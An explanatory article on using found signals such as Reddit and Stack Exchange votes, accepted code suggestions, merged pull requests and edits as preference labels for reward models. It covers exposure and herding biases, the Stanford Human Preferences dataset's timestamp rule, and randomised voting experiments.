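# Upvotes, accepted code, merged pull requests and edits as preference labels for creative writing and code

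## How everyday behaviour becomes a preference label

A preference label is a record that a person judged one text better than another, or judged a single text good enough to use. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train on such labels when no program can check whether an output is right. Companies pay people to compare texts for some of these labels. Others come from what people do anyway. Readers upvote stories, programmers accept suggested lines of code, maintainers of software projects merge changes, and writers rework drafts. Labels of this kind cost very little and exist in enormous numbers. They also reflect much besides quality, because hardly anyone who votes or merges is trying to produce training data.

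The need for labels is clearest in fiction, because a program can't check a model's short story against a correct answer as it can with an arithmetic problem. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) points out that two authors who start from the same prompt may write quite different stories, both valid. Experts with a scoring rubric can judge the stories reliably, but their time is expensive.

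Code can be partly checked with unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. These tests catch wrong behaviour but not poor design. In an example from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for the maintainability of AI-written code, a coding agent has to extend a small addition function to more types of number. One solution copies the whole function for each type. It passes every test, but the next programmer has to keep several copies consistent.

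In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of well-known Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after the study adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The study is good evidence that code can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer, but it does not measure what current models can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt, without the rounds of feedback that a human contributor gets.

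### From a pair to a score

When a task has no answer key, developers compare responses instead. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A reward model learns from preference labels to score any response, and its scores can then guide the training of another model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together.

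The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). If p is written as e to the power r, where the score r can be any number, this becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap between the scores counts: add 100 to both and nothing changes, so a score means nothing by itself. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice:

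$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})$$

Suppose a reward model currently scores story A at 1.2 and story B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted probability that A is chosen is 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the label marks A as chosen, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if it marks B. Training then shifts the two scores to reduce the loss. The strength of the pull on the gap equals the probability the model had assigned to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.31 if A was chosen and 0.69 if B was. In this example, the surprising label therefore pulls more than twice as hard as the expected one, whether the surprise reflects something real about the stories or an accident of how the label was produced.

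The loss has no term for quality, and over many pairs it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual label frequencies. If longer stories are marked "chosen" in most pairs, the scores will rise with length, whatever the reason. Length is then a possible confounder, something other than quality that predicts the label. Requiring both responses to answer the same prompt removes some confounders. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. A model that compared stories across prompts could then learn to score first-person stories higher. Comparing stories written for the same horror prompt removes the effect of the prompt, but the stories may still differ in posting time or length.

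*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive, that one number can express them, and that separate pairs are independent, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Votes conflict with the independence assumption because pairs share scores. Ten stories under one prompt yield up to 45 pairs from only ten scores, so if luck raises one story's score, it affects up to nine pairs.

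### Found and commissioned labels

A commissioned label is a preference label from someone a developer has asked, and usually paid, to compare or rate texts. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models, describes a typical procedure in which annotators write a prompt, receive two responses from the model, and choose between them using the developer's criteria, in that case for helpfulness and safety. The developer controls which texts annotators compare, and every annotator sees both.

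A found label comes from something people did for their own reasons, such as voting, accepting, merging or editing. Spangher and colleagues also distinguish judgments that researchers find from those they elicit. They argue for using found judgments because people learn a field's standards from them too. A young academic, for example, reads the official criteria but also watches which papers get accepted and which win prizes. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) makes an earlier argument about web search, that a paid assessor has to guess what people meant by a query, whereas the person who typed it acts on their own need. A similar difference seems to exist between someone who reads ghost stories for pleasure and someone who is paid to read forty in an afternoon.

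Asking users for feedback can disrupt a conversation, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the reactions already present in chat logs. Training on the content of these reactions, beyond whether they were positive or negative, helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Commissioned labels come from paid comparisons, which have errors of their own, so they can't be treated as the truth when judging found labels. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators do the same. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgments about values, where the researchers expect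 the problem to matter most, so the figure does not carry over to a choice between two stories.

### Four kinds of trace

Community votes come from forum readers, who vote stories or answers up or down. They see whatever the site places near the top of the page, often with its current score, and they want to be entertained, to thank the author, or to push a favourite upwards. A researcher later pairs two texts and labels the one with the higher vote total as chosen, though a voter may have read only one of them.

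A coding assistant suggests the next line or block while a programmer is working. The programmer accepts it with one keystroke or dismisses it by continuing to type. Because the programmer usually sees only one suggestion, the response gives a yes or no rather than a comparison between two suggestions. The programmer also wants to get on with the work, and may accept a suggestion that is wrong in one place if fixing it is quicker than typing the whole thing. The assistant can log every suggestion it displays, so its makers can compute an acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. Outsiders who count votes on a forum seldom know how many people saw each post, which they would need to compute a similar rate.

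A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which a maintainer merges or closes. The maintainer judges the changed lines, the author's explanation and usually some test results together, and wants to keep the project manageable for years as well as shorten the queue of requests. A message explaining what changed and why, and a change with a single purpose, were among the strongest predictors of a merge that Spangher and colleagues could put into words. A reward model trained on only the code will wrongly attribute the message's effect on the decision to the code. Maintainers also disagree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. As a baseline, the reviewers in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told where the changes came from, and accepted about 68%. The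 conditions were somewhat artificial (old issues, no live automated checks), but rejecting about a third of previously merged changes is still a large disagreement.

Of the four traces, only edits come with two versions to compare. When a writer changes a model's draft, the edited version can be labelled as chosen and the draft as rejected. The writer has read at least the altered passages closely, and the location of each change shows what was wrong, which a vote never does. But the writer wants a text fit to send or publish, so they stop editing when it is good enough. Some changes also add information missing from the prompt, such as a client's name or a magazine's house style. A model cannot learn to supply this information from the pair, though it may well learn that texts containing names are preferred.

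### Exposure

Most of the trouble with votes follows from a simple piece of arithmetic. Exposure is the number of people who saw an item and so could have judged it. The net approval rate is upvotes minus downvotes, as a share of those people. Then

**expected score = exposure × net approval rate**

If 10,000 readers see story A and a net 1% approve of it, its score is 100. If 2,000 readers see story B and a net 3% approve, its score is 60. A preference pair built on the raw scores marks A as chosen, although B's approval rate is three times as high. With 10,000 readers, B would have scored about 300. In general, the less-liked item scores higher whenever its advantage in exposure is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in approval. A scores higher here because it had five times as many readers, which outweighs B's threefold lead in approval. Doubling both audiences would not correct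 the label, because A would still lead by 200 to 120.

*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) uses the same decomposition to study the link-sharing sites Reddit and Hacker News. It defines an article's quality as the relative number of votes the article would have received, free of bias, if equal numbers of people had seen every article. Outsiders can see the votes but not how many people saw the article, so an article with five votes may have had five viewers or 500.

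Exposure can differ greatly by accident. Hacker News ranks articles in pages of thirty, and few users turn to the second page. Stoddard selected articles that entered the ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission, so their reception until then was practically the same. The page they started on depended on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Articles that started on the first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

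Scores still have some value as preference labels. Across Hacker News and five Reddit communities, the rank correlation between final score and estimated quality ran from 0.54 to 0.80, stronger than Stoddard had expected. The quality estimates come from a statistical model of the votes themselves, but the same method did well on an earlier music experiment in which some listeners saw the songs in random order, without download counts. A more serious limitation is that the correlations cover only items that got a reasonable amount of attention. Of some 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the two-week study in 2014, only about 1,500 reached the main ranking. So while a high score is fair evidence that people liked something, an item may have a very low score only because nobody saw it.

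Both factors in the equation can also depend on the current score. A high score moves an item up the page, where more people see it and vote on it. The score can change the approval rate too, since people tend to vote in the direction of the total they see (herding). Earlier posts have longer to collect votes, so some datasets apply a timestamp rule, keeping a pair only if the later-posted item has the higher score.

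### What a missing action means

A reader who leaves without voting on a story may have disliked it, may have enjoyed it but never votes on anything, or may not have scrolled far enough to see it. In the simplest version of this problem, which Joachims and colleagues describe for search results, a person clicks on a result if and only if they have examined it and found it relevant. Without a click, we can't tell whether they found the result irrelevant or never examined it. Joachims and colleagues therefore use only the clicks and weight each one by the inverse of the probability that the person examined the result. A click in a position that one searcher in ten examines counts ten times as much as a click in a position that everyone examines. This method requires an estimate of those probabilities, which a search company can get by shuffling a few results but someone who downloads old forum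 threads cannot.

Even someone who has read the text may not act on it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models the observed signal as a product, Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the response and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on such a response, for instance by copying it. Y is 1 only when both are 1. In the other three cases Y is 0, so the signal can't distinguish a user who disliked the response from one who liked it but wasn't disposed to act. The disposition also varies with the kind of text. People copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a good reply in a conversation.

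Suppose users like half of 100 factual answers and half of 100 conversational replies. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like and 10% of the replies they like, the log will contain 40 copied factual answers and 5 copied replies. Treating every uncopied response as disliked would then make factual answers appear eight times as popular, although users like the two equally. Applying the same correction to all uncopied responses would not fix this, because users like one in six of the uncopied factual answers but almost half of the uncopied replies.

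Wang and colleagues try to estimate liking and the disposition to act together, and they prove that the resulting objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the hidden combinations are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the log determines only the product of the two factors. A text that people like but seldom act on can leave the same record as one that they seldom like but readily act on. Their experiments used datasets with explicit ratings and simulated the missing responses, so they could check the results against true preferences, which a real log doesn't contain.

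When people don't upvote a story, accept code or edit a draft, the reason can be unclear. A pull request left open for a year has not been judged, and one that a maintainer closes may have been a duplicate. A programmer who types past a suggestion may never have looked at it. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) treats what a community allows to persist as one sign of what it prefers. This is reasonable for a forum where active moderators remove content, but less safe for a paragraph that a tired writer left unchanged on the last page of a long draft.

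## Stanford Human Preferences: votes on Reddit answers

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits. In many of them, people post questions, others answer in comments, and readers vote the comments up or down. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, released publicly by Stanford's natural language processing group, turns those votes into 385,563 preference pairs for training reward models. It uses the timestamp rule to cancel the head start of early answers.

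### Forum votes before SHP

Anthropic had already trained on forum votes, without such a rule. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained reward models on public data first so that the models would need fewer commissioned labels. They made 1.1 million pairs from about fifty subreddits, including r/programming and r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories in response to prompts. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored passage as the chosen text. The most, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow.

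In the Stack Exchange data, each answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. Answers with 7 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. If the asker accepted the one with 7, it becomes the chosen answer despite having fewer votes. Because of the logarithm, the gap between two scores depends roughly on the ratio of their upvotes, so 15 upvotes against 7 count for as much as 255 against 127.

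This first stage helped most when commissioned labels were scarce. With 500 pairs for the final training, it clearly improved models above roughly a billion parameters, but the benefit was smaller with 5,000. The tests covered summaries, common-sense completions and moral judgments, so they give no direct evidence about stories. The first stage transferred well only when the model also learned to imitate the better text in each pair. Askell and colleagues suspected that training on comparisons alone had taught the model trivial features such as length.

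They also found that separate "good" and "bad" labels transferred better than rankings of two texts. Replacing each ranking with these cruder labels raised accuracy after 500 further pairs by about five points. They suggest that a model has to unlearn one forum's ranking before it can learn another. If so, votes may be more useful for roughly separating good answers from bad ones than for ranking two decent answers.

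### How SHP selects its pairs

SHP's creators chose 18 subreddits that have at least 100,000 subscribers and where readers value answers for being helpful and the answers have some objective basis. The requirement for an objective basis rules out most creative writing. The largest source is r/askengineers, with 62,888 pairs, and the smallest is r/asksocialscience, with 3,041. None of the subreddits is about programming, and the closest to fiction is r/asksciencefiction, where people answer questions about invented worlds.

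Reddit made it hard to get more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the creators searched for 25 similar posts for each of these and collected up to 7,500 per subreddit. They kept unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score (one plus upvotes minus downvotes) of at least 10, and left out adult content. Comments needed a score of at least 2 and could not come from moderators, deleted users or the person who wrote the post. Because a few posts attract very many comments, the creators collected at most 50 per post, which still allows up to 1,225 pairs from one post.

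These thresholds mean that both answers in every pair had more upvotes than downvotes and replied to a popular post. A model trained on SHP therefore learns to tell a liked answer from a better-liked one, but has no examples of answers with more downvotes than upvotes to learn from.

### The timestamp rule, step by step

The creators compare two comments that reply directly to the same post. They keep the pair only if the later comment has the higher score, and they label that comment as chosen. They randomise which comment comes first in the record so that a model can't infer the label from the order.

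Suppose a thread has three answers, posted at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, with scores of 90, 40 and 60. The 9:00 answer has a higher score than both later answers, so the dataset excludes both of its pairs, which leaves out the thread's highest-scoring answer entirely. The dataset keeps only the pair of the 10:00 and 11:00 answers, with the 11:00 answer as chosen.

The reasoning follows from the relation between net votes (n), exposure (E) and net approval rate (a). For an early and a late answer

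$$\frac{a_{late}}{a_{early}} = \frac{n_{late}}{n_{early}} \times \frac{E_{early}}{E_{late}}$$

If at least as many people saw the early answer as the late one, the last fraction is 1 or more, and the ratio of the late answer's approval rate to the early answer's is at least the ratio of their votes. If the late answer has 60 net votes and the early one has 40, the late answer's approval rate must be at least 1.5 times as high. If twice as many people saw the early answer, it is 3 times as high. The rule can be applied without knowing how many people saw each answer, as long as it is known which one more people saw.

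The dataset card, the page that documents SHP, contradicts itself on this rule. Its list of selection criteria requires the preferred comment to have been written "no later than" the other, which would keep the pairs that the rule should discard. But the card also defines a field for the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other, and states that this number is never negative. The card's rationale for the rule also has the preferred comment coming later. In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, the creators also explain that the higher-scoring comment had to overcome the other's advantage. The listed criterion almost certainly swaps the two comments' letters by mistake, so the field definitions are the ones to follow.

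### What the rule discards

An early answer may outscore a later one because it had more exposure or because it is better, and the rule discards the pair in either case. Apart from comments posted in the same second, the first comment in a thread can therefore only be a rejected answer, even if it is entirely correct, and the last can only be a chosen one.

This creates a new confounder, because any trait that is more common in later answers will also be more common in chosen ones, even if voters don't care about it. Suppose that length has no effect on votes, but the later answer is longer in 70 of 100 pairs because people who reply late have taken more time. If votes are random, the later answer leads in 50 pairs, and the rule keeps only those. The chosen answer is the longer one in 35 of them. A model that always picks the longer answer would therefore be right on 70% of the kept pairs,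 but on only half of the original 100.

The figures are invented, but early and late comments do differ. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024), a language model rated 3.16 million comments from eleven mental-health subreddits. Comments from the first half hour got lower ratings on every measure than those from the next half hour, and expressions of empathy kept increasing slightly after that. The ratings are a model's, and the subreddits are not those in SHP, but if SHP's threads have a similar pattern, some of what a reward model learns from them will reflect posting order. The dataset card gives no result for a simple baseline, such as always choosing the longer answer, which would help show how large the problem is.

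### When the later answer has more readers

The rule also assumes that an earlier comment has had more exposure, which seems right on average. Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrive evenly over time and vote at random for one of the comments already there. Early comments gained more votes than late ones in the simulation, but the first 30% of comments on real posts did even better. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to ranking, because readers look at the top comments and Reddit places the earlier of two tied comments higher. But most comments come within a day of the post, so readers probably come early too. That would explain some of the difference, and it would also give early comments more exposure.

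The order can be reversed within a single thread. By default, Reddit sorts replies by "best", which *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes as the ratio of upvotes to downvotes. A new comment with a few upvotes and no downvotes can therefore appear above an older one with more votes of both kinds. This matters most if many more readers then arrive, as can happen suddenly when a thread reaches Reddit's front page. Stoddard describes the front page as a mixture of posts from the subreddits a user subscribes to.

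A hypothetical thread has two answers. The early one has had 200 readers, 8 upvotes and 2 downvotes. The late one has had 50 readers, 3 upvotes and no downvotes, so the late one is on top. The thread then reaches the front page, where 10,000 people open it and read the top answer, but only 1,000 scroll on to the second. If net approval among these readers is 1% for the late answer and 3% for the early one, they gain 100 and 30 votes. The final scores are 104 for the late answer and 37 for the early one, counting the one point with which every comment starts. The timestamp rule keeps this pair and labels the late answer as chosen, although the early one's net approval rate was three times as high among the front-page readers who saw it. If all 10,000 had read both, the early answer would have won by 307 to 104.

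The label is wrong because three early votes put one answer on top just before the front page brought in new readers. If all of those readers had seen both answers, the early one would still have had slightly more exposure and the rule would have been safe. The time of day also matters. In the data of *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017), Reddit posts submitted at 6 a.m. had a mean score of about 64, and those submitted at 7 a.m. about 93. These figures are for posts rather than comments, but they suggest that an hour's head start can add very little exposure when few people are awake.

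On the discussion page, SHP's creators agree that visibility and herding give early voters more influence than later ones. But they argue that the direction of the preference is still valid, because the later comment must have overcome the earlier comment's advantages at some point. In the example, it did so with three votes from 50 readers. That is very weak evidence of what 10,000 people prefer, so the direction can be wrong too.

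Users of the dataset can reduce the risk by filtering on the time between the two comments, which is in every record, or on the score ratio. A head start of a day is better evidence of greater exposure than one of two minutes. If the chosen answer has three times as many net votes, the label would be wrong only if that answer had more than three times as many readers. However, a ratio filter doesn't reliably remove pairs with few votes. A minimum ratio of 2 would keep a pair with scores of 4 and 2, which reflect only three net votes and one from other users, but drop a pair with scores of 700 and 400.

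### Results in 2023

Stanford NLP trained FLAN-T5-xl, a Google language model with 3 billion parameters, to predict SHP's labels. It picked the answer voters preferred in 72 to 73% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy ranged from 65 to 80% across individual subreddits. Models trained on one subreddit did poorly on unrelated ones, so SHP's creators advise against, for example, training on cooking answers and testing on answers about cars. Voters in unrelated subreddits evidently reward different things.

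Training on fewer pairs worked better in a test on the cooking subreddit. The creators used only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and no more than five from each post. Accuracy rose on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and did not fall on the rest. The limit per post matters because the same comment can appear in dozens of pairs, and a model that has memorised the comment gets all of them right in training.

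Stanford NLP used the same filters for *SteamSHP-XL*, a published reward model based on FLAN-T5-xl. It was trained on 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples, including commissioned labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people compared replies from a language model. The model reads a post with two answers and outputs the letter of the better one. To score a single answer, a user pairs it with an empty one and takes the probability that the model picks the real answer as the score. Average accuracy was 72.8%, ranging from 67.4% on baking to 80.7% on legal advice, with 73.1% on the commissioned labels.

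The creators take the similar accuracies on SHP and HH-RLHF as a sign that the voting biases matter little in practice. They add that the filtered SHP labels contain more "usable information" than the commissioned ones. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced this measure of how easy a dataset is for a given kind of model. But labels can be easy to predict without being good, as they would be if the longer answer were always marked as chosen. The test pairs also passed through the same timestamp rule as the training pairs, so a model that had learned to recognise late answers would do well on both. An accuracy of 72.8% therefore measures agreement with filtered votes, but doesn't show how well those votes match readers' preferences.

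Stanford NLP warns that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources, except in r/askhistorians, where moderators expect them. It also warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and that herding may make the result differ from what the same people would choose if they voted independently.

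### Stack Exchange and programming

In July 2023 the group uploaded a much larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), with 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. It adds subjects that SHP lacked, including programming, from sources such as Stack Overflow, the Code Review site and r/webdev, and writing and screenwriting, from subreddits that mostly discuss the craft. The thresholds for Stack Exchange are looser. A question needs a score of 5, and an answer may have a negative score, because the creators expect a negative score there to mean a wrong answer rather than an abusive one. A reward model for code can learn from such answers, which SHP excluded.

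The timestamp rule helps with code in a way it doesn't with cooking, because a programming answer can be correct when posted and obsolete two years later, yet keep its old votes. The rule removes pairs in which the older answer still leads. But exposure is no easier to work out on Stack Exchange than on Reddit. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) notes that Stack Exchange by default orders answers by their votes so far. An answer's position and visible score therefore rise together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being seen first from herding.

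Researchers still use SHP. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses four of its subreddits, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, as separate domains in experiments on training with preference labels. It uses the labels as supplied, so any bias from the timestamp rule is in both the training and test data.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, compared Reddit with Quora and Stack Exchange. They collected their own 800,000 pairs from each site, rather than using SHP's, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. On a test of people's choices between chatbot answers, the model trained on Reddit agreed with 55.1% of the choices, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 62.8% for Stack Exchange. Stack Exchange also came first on the other four benchmarks. A model trained only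 on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well as one trained on the whole network, so a wide range of subjects can't be the main reason for its lead. The sites also differ in moderation, voting habits and much else, and the comparison can't show which of these matters.

Wang, Lin and colleagues then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data steadily improved the detection of answers with deliberate flaws, and the largest model also got better at recognising correct code and mathematics. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no steady gain. Answer length explains part of this. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy then rose slowly on the pairs with a shorter chosen answer and held steady on the others.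 So a large enough set of votes can correct a preference for length learned from a small set, if it contains enough pairs in which the shorter answer won.

The votes were more useful as a first stage of training, before other labels. When the researchers trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons from trained annotators, starting from the Stack Exchange model raised accuracy on one test of code correctness from 70.5% to 78.8%. That gain almost vanished when they replaced the 7,000 comparisons with a collection of about 800,000. They also trained a language model using each of two reward models, one with the Stack Exchange stage and one without. The stage raised the language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an in-house code benchmark, and from 73.5 to 78.1 on one for creative writing.

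The gain in creative writing is surprising, given that votes on technical answers had done so little for subjective preference. The benchmark uses an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide which of two texts is better. This judge rated the stories higher, but human readers might not agree. The reward model's preferences in fiction also did not come from Stack Exchange alone, since both versions were also trained on Alibaba's own preference data.

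### Reddit's terms

SHP's creators collected their data under the terms of Reddit's API, without any agreement with the company. Those terms treated users as the owners of their posts. In 2023 Reddit added a clause, quoted in The Decoder's *Reddit ends its role as a free AI training data goldmine*, that prohibits training models on posts without the rights holders' express permission. For a dataset like SHP, that would mean asking thousands of commenters for permission.

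Reddit has since begun to make money by licensing its users' posts. Tom's Hardware's *Reddit reportedly selling its users' content to an AI company* put the value of one licence at $60 million a year. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that he did not object to AI training on Reddit data but wanted "clear terms". Users grant Reddit a licence that includes training AI on their posts, according to a passage of the user agreement that Dr_Jeff (2026) recorded in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* for a site that monitors terms of service.

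For everyone else, Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* forbids using the data to train models without written approval, even for non-commercial work. Academic researchers have to apply for access. Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025) describes Reddit's lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that Reddit accuses of scraping its content or supplying the means to do so. Anyone who wanted to rebuild SHP from newer threads, perhaps with a better rule, would now need Reddit's approval. Stack Exchange publishes its content under a Creative Commons licence, which requires attribution and requires adaptations to carry the same licence.

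## A randomised experiment on the effect of a first vote

SHP's creators put the effect of herding at up to 25 to 32%. These figures come from *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013). The researchers tested whether a single random vote on a new comment changes how later readers vote. They ran the experiment for five months on a news-aggregation site that they can't name for legal reasons, though Aral told MIT News it works much like Reddit. They gave each of 101,281 comments an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote or no vote as soon as it appeared.

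### Why the votes had to be random

Comments with high scores tend to collect more up-votes. Herding and quality would each produce this pattern. Imagine a site with equal numbers of good and mediocre comments, where 10% of readers up-vote a good one, 5% up-vote a mediocre one, and nobody looks at the scores. Two thirds of the comments that get an up-vote from their first reader will be good. Later readers will therefore up-vote this group 8.3% of the time and the other comments 7.4% of the time. The first vote will seem to have attracted others, although it had no effect.

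If chance decides which comments get the first vote, every group has about the same mix of good and mediocre comments, so a later difference between the groups must come from the vote. Researchers who can't intervene on a site must rely on assumptions. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* uses instrumental variables, a method that requires a variable that shifted the early votes and could have affected later votes only through them. Data can't confirm the second condition, so researchers have to assume it.

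The experiment measures only part of herding, because readers could also see the scores of untreated comments and may have followed those. It measures the effect of one extra vote, which may be much smaller than the effect of displaying scores at all.

### What one vote changed

An artificial up-vote made the next reader of a comment 32% more likely to up-vote it. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 1,000 readers would otherwise have up-voted the comment, 66 would do so after the artificial vote. Artificial up-votes also raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Artificial down-votes led to further down-votes, but also to up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them. These comments ended with scores indistinguishable from those of the control group, according to a press report carried by Observatório da Imprensa.

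Part of the reason is that both kinds of artificial vote made more people vote, on a site where most votes are up-votes. If 80 of 100 votes are up-votes, the net score is 60. With 120 votes in the same proportion, it is 72. An artificial down-vote that draws attention to a comment can therefore partly offset its own effect on the score.

Greater turnout does not fully explain the effect of an artificial up-vote. Because the same users appeared repeatedly in the data, the researchers could check whether the up-vote had simply attracted people who up-vote most things. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence of that, but finds that groups of users cast a larger share of up-votes after seeing an artificial one. Some readers, then, judged the same comment more favourably because someone else seemed to like it.

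The asymmetry means that early luck inflates some high scores on this site more than it depresses low ones, so a lucky vote may be more likely to get a comment labelled as chosen than an unlucky vote is to get it labelled as rejected. The sociologist Duncan Watts asked in MIT News whether the tilt towards positive votes was peculiar to the site. The Reddit results below suggest that the asymmetry, at least, does not hold everywhere.

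The effect also varied by topic, with up-votes leading to herding under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. These differences don't establish that votes on fiction are prone to herding and votes on code are not, because the IT topic covered news rather than code, and some topics may have had too few comments for the effect to show. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether the subjectivity of a topic might matter, but the experiment was not designed to answer that.

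The effect also depended on ties between users, who could mark others as liked or disliked. A commenter's friends tended to correct an artificial down-vote, but enemies did not tend to correct an artificial up-vote.

### Random votes on Reddit

Three biases can raise a score without any difference in quality. Popularity bias comes from readers seeing the current score, timing bias from being posted early, and visibility bias from a good position on the page. The news site listed comments by recency, so an artificial vote changed the score that readers saw without moving the comment. The 25% effect therefore mainly measures popularity bias. On Reddit, a vote also changes a comment's position.

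From September 2013 to January 2014, researchers ran an experiment on Reddit. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) first described it, and *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reported it with a companion experiment on comments. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the post's final score, and the researchers removed their own vote from it. Across 93,019 posts, an up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. Posts with the extra up-vote were also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. The researchers attribute most of this gain to the higher position the up-vote gave a post.

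The companion experiment tested votes on new comments under posts that were gaining popularity. An up-vote did not significantly raise the average final score, although rank-based tests, which suit such lopsided data better, did detect a difference. A down-vote cut the average by 37%. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one down-vote may be enough to hide a comment from readers who might otherwise have corrected the vote. Friends are also rarer on Reddit, where more than 99.9% of the comments the researchers examined were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

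The comment results deserve less trust than the post results. The program was supposed to choose each treatment with equal probability, but 35,704 comments got an up-vote, 31,830 a down-vote and 28,952 neither. Chance alone would almost never produce such unequal groups, so something else affected which group a comment ended up in, and the groups may have differed in ways other than the treatment. The three groups of posts are nearly the same size.

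For posts, a vote delayed by an hour had about the same effect as an immediate one. For comments, the effect of an up-vote shrank as the delay grew and was no longer detectable when the vote came an hour late.

### The effect of position

Reddit users are about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, according to *Consumers and Curators* (2017), but this may be partly because the top post is better. Stack Exchange offers a cleaner comparison because it listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, and in random order after that. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compares about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it.

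They compared how often a vote went to the older of two answers with the same score when the older one was always listed first and when the order was random. The older answer had the same head start in both cases, so the main difference was its position. It was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first. But random order still puts it first half the time, so this understates the effect of moving up one place. With 15 answers on the page, the older answer got about 45% of the votes when listed first and about 35% in random order, which implies about 25% when listed second. Moving up one place therefore nearly doubled its chances. The effect was weaker with fewer answers, and the average Stack Exchange question has only about three.

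The researchers also ran an experiment in which paid workers were asked to choose the most correct of two or eight real answers to questions about English. One group saw the answers in random order without scores. The other saw them ranked by scores, without knowing that the scores were random. With eight answers, the second group chose one from the top half 68% of the time, even though the ranking was unrelated to quality. Among answers in the same position, a higher score made no significant difference. That does not rule out popularity bias, because answers with higher scores always appeared higher on the page.

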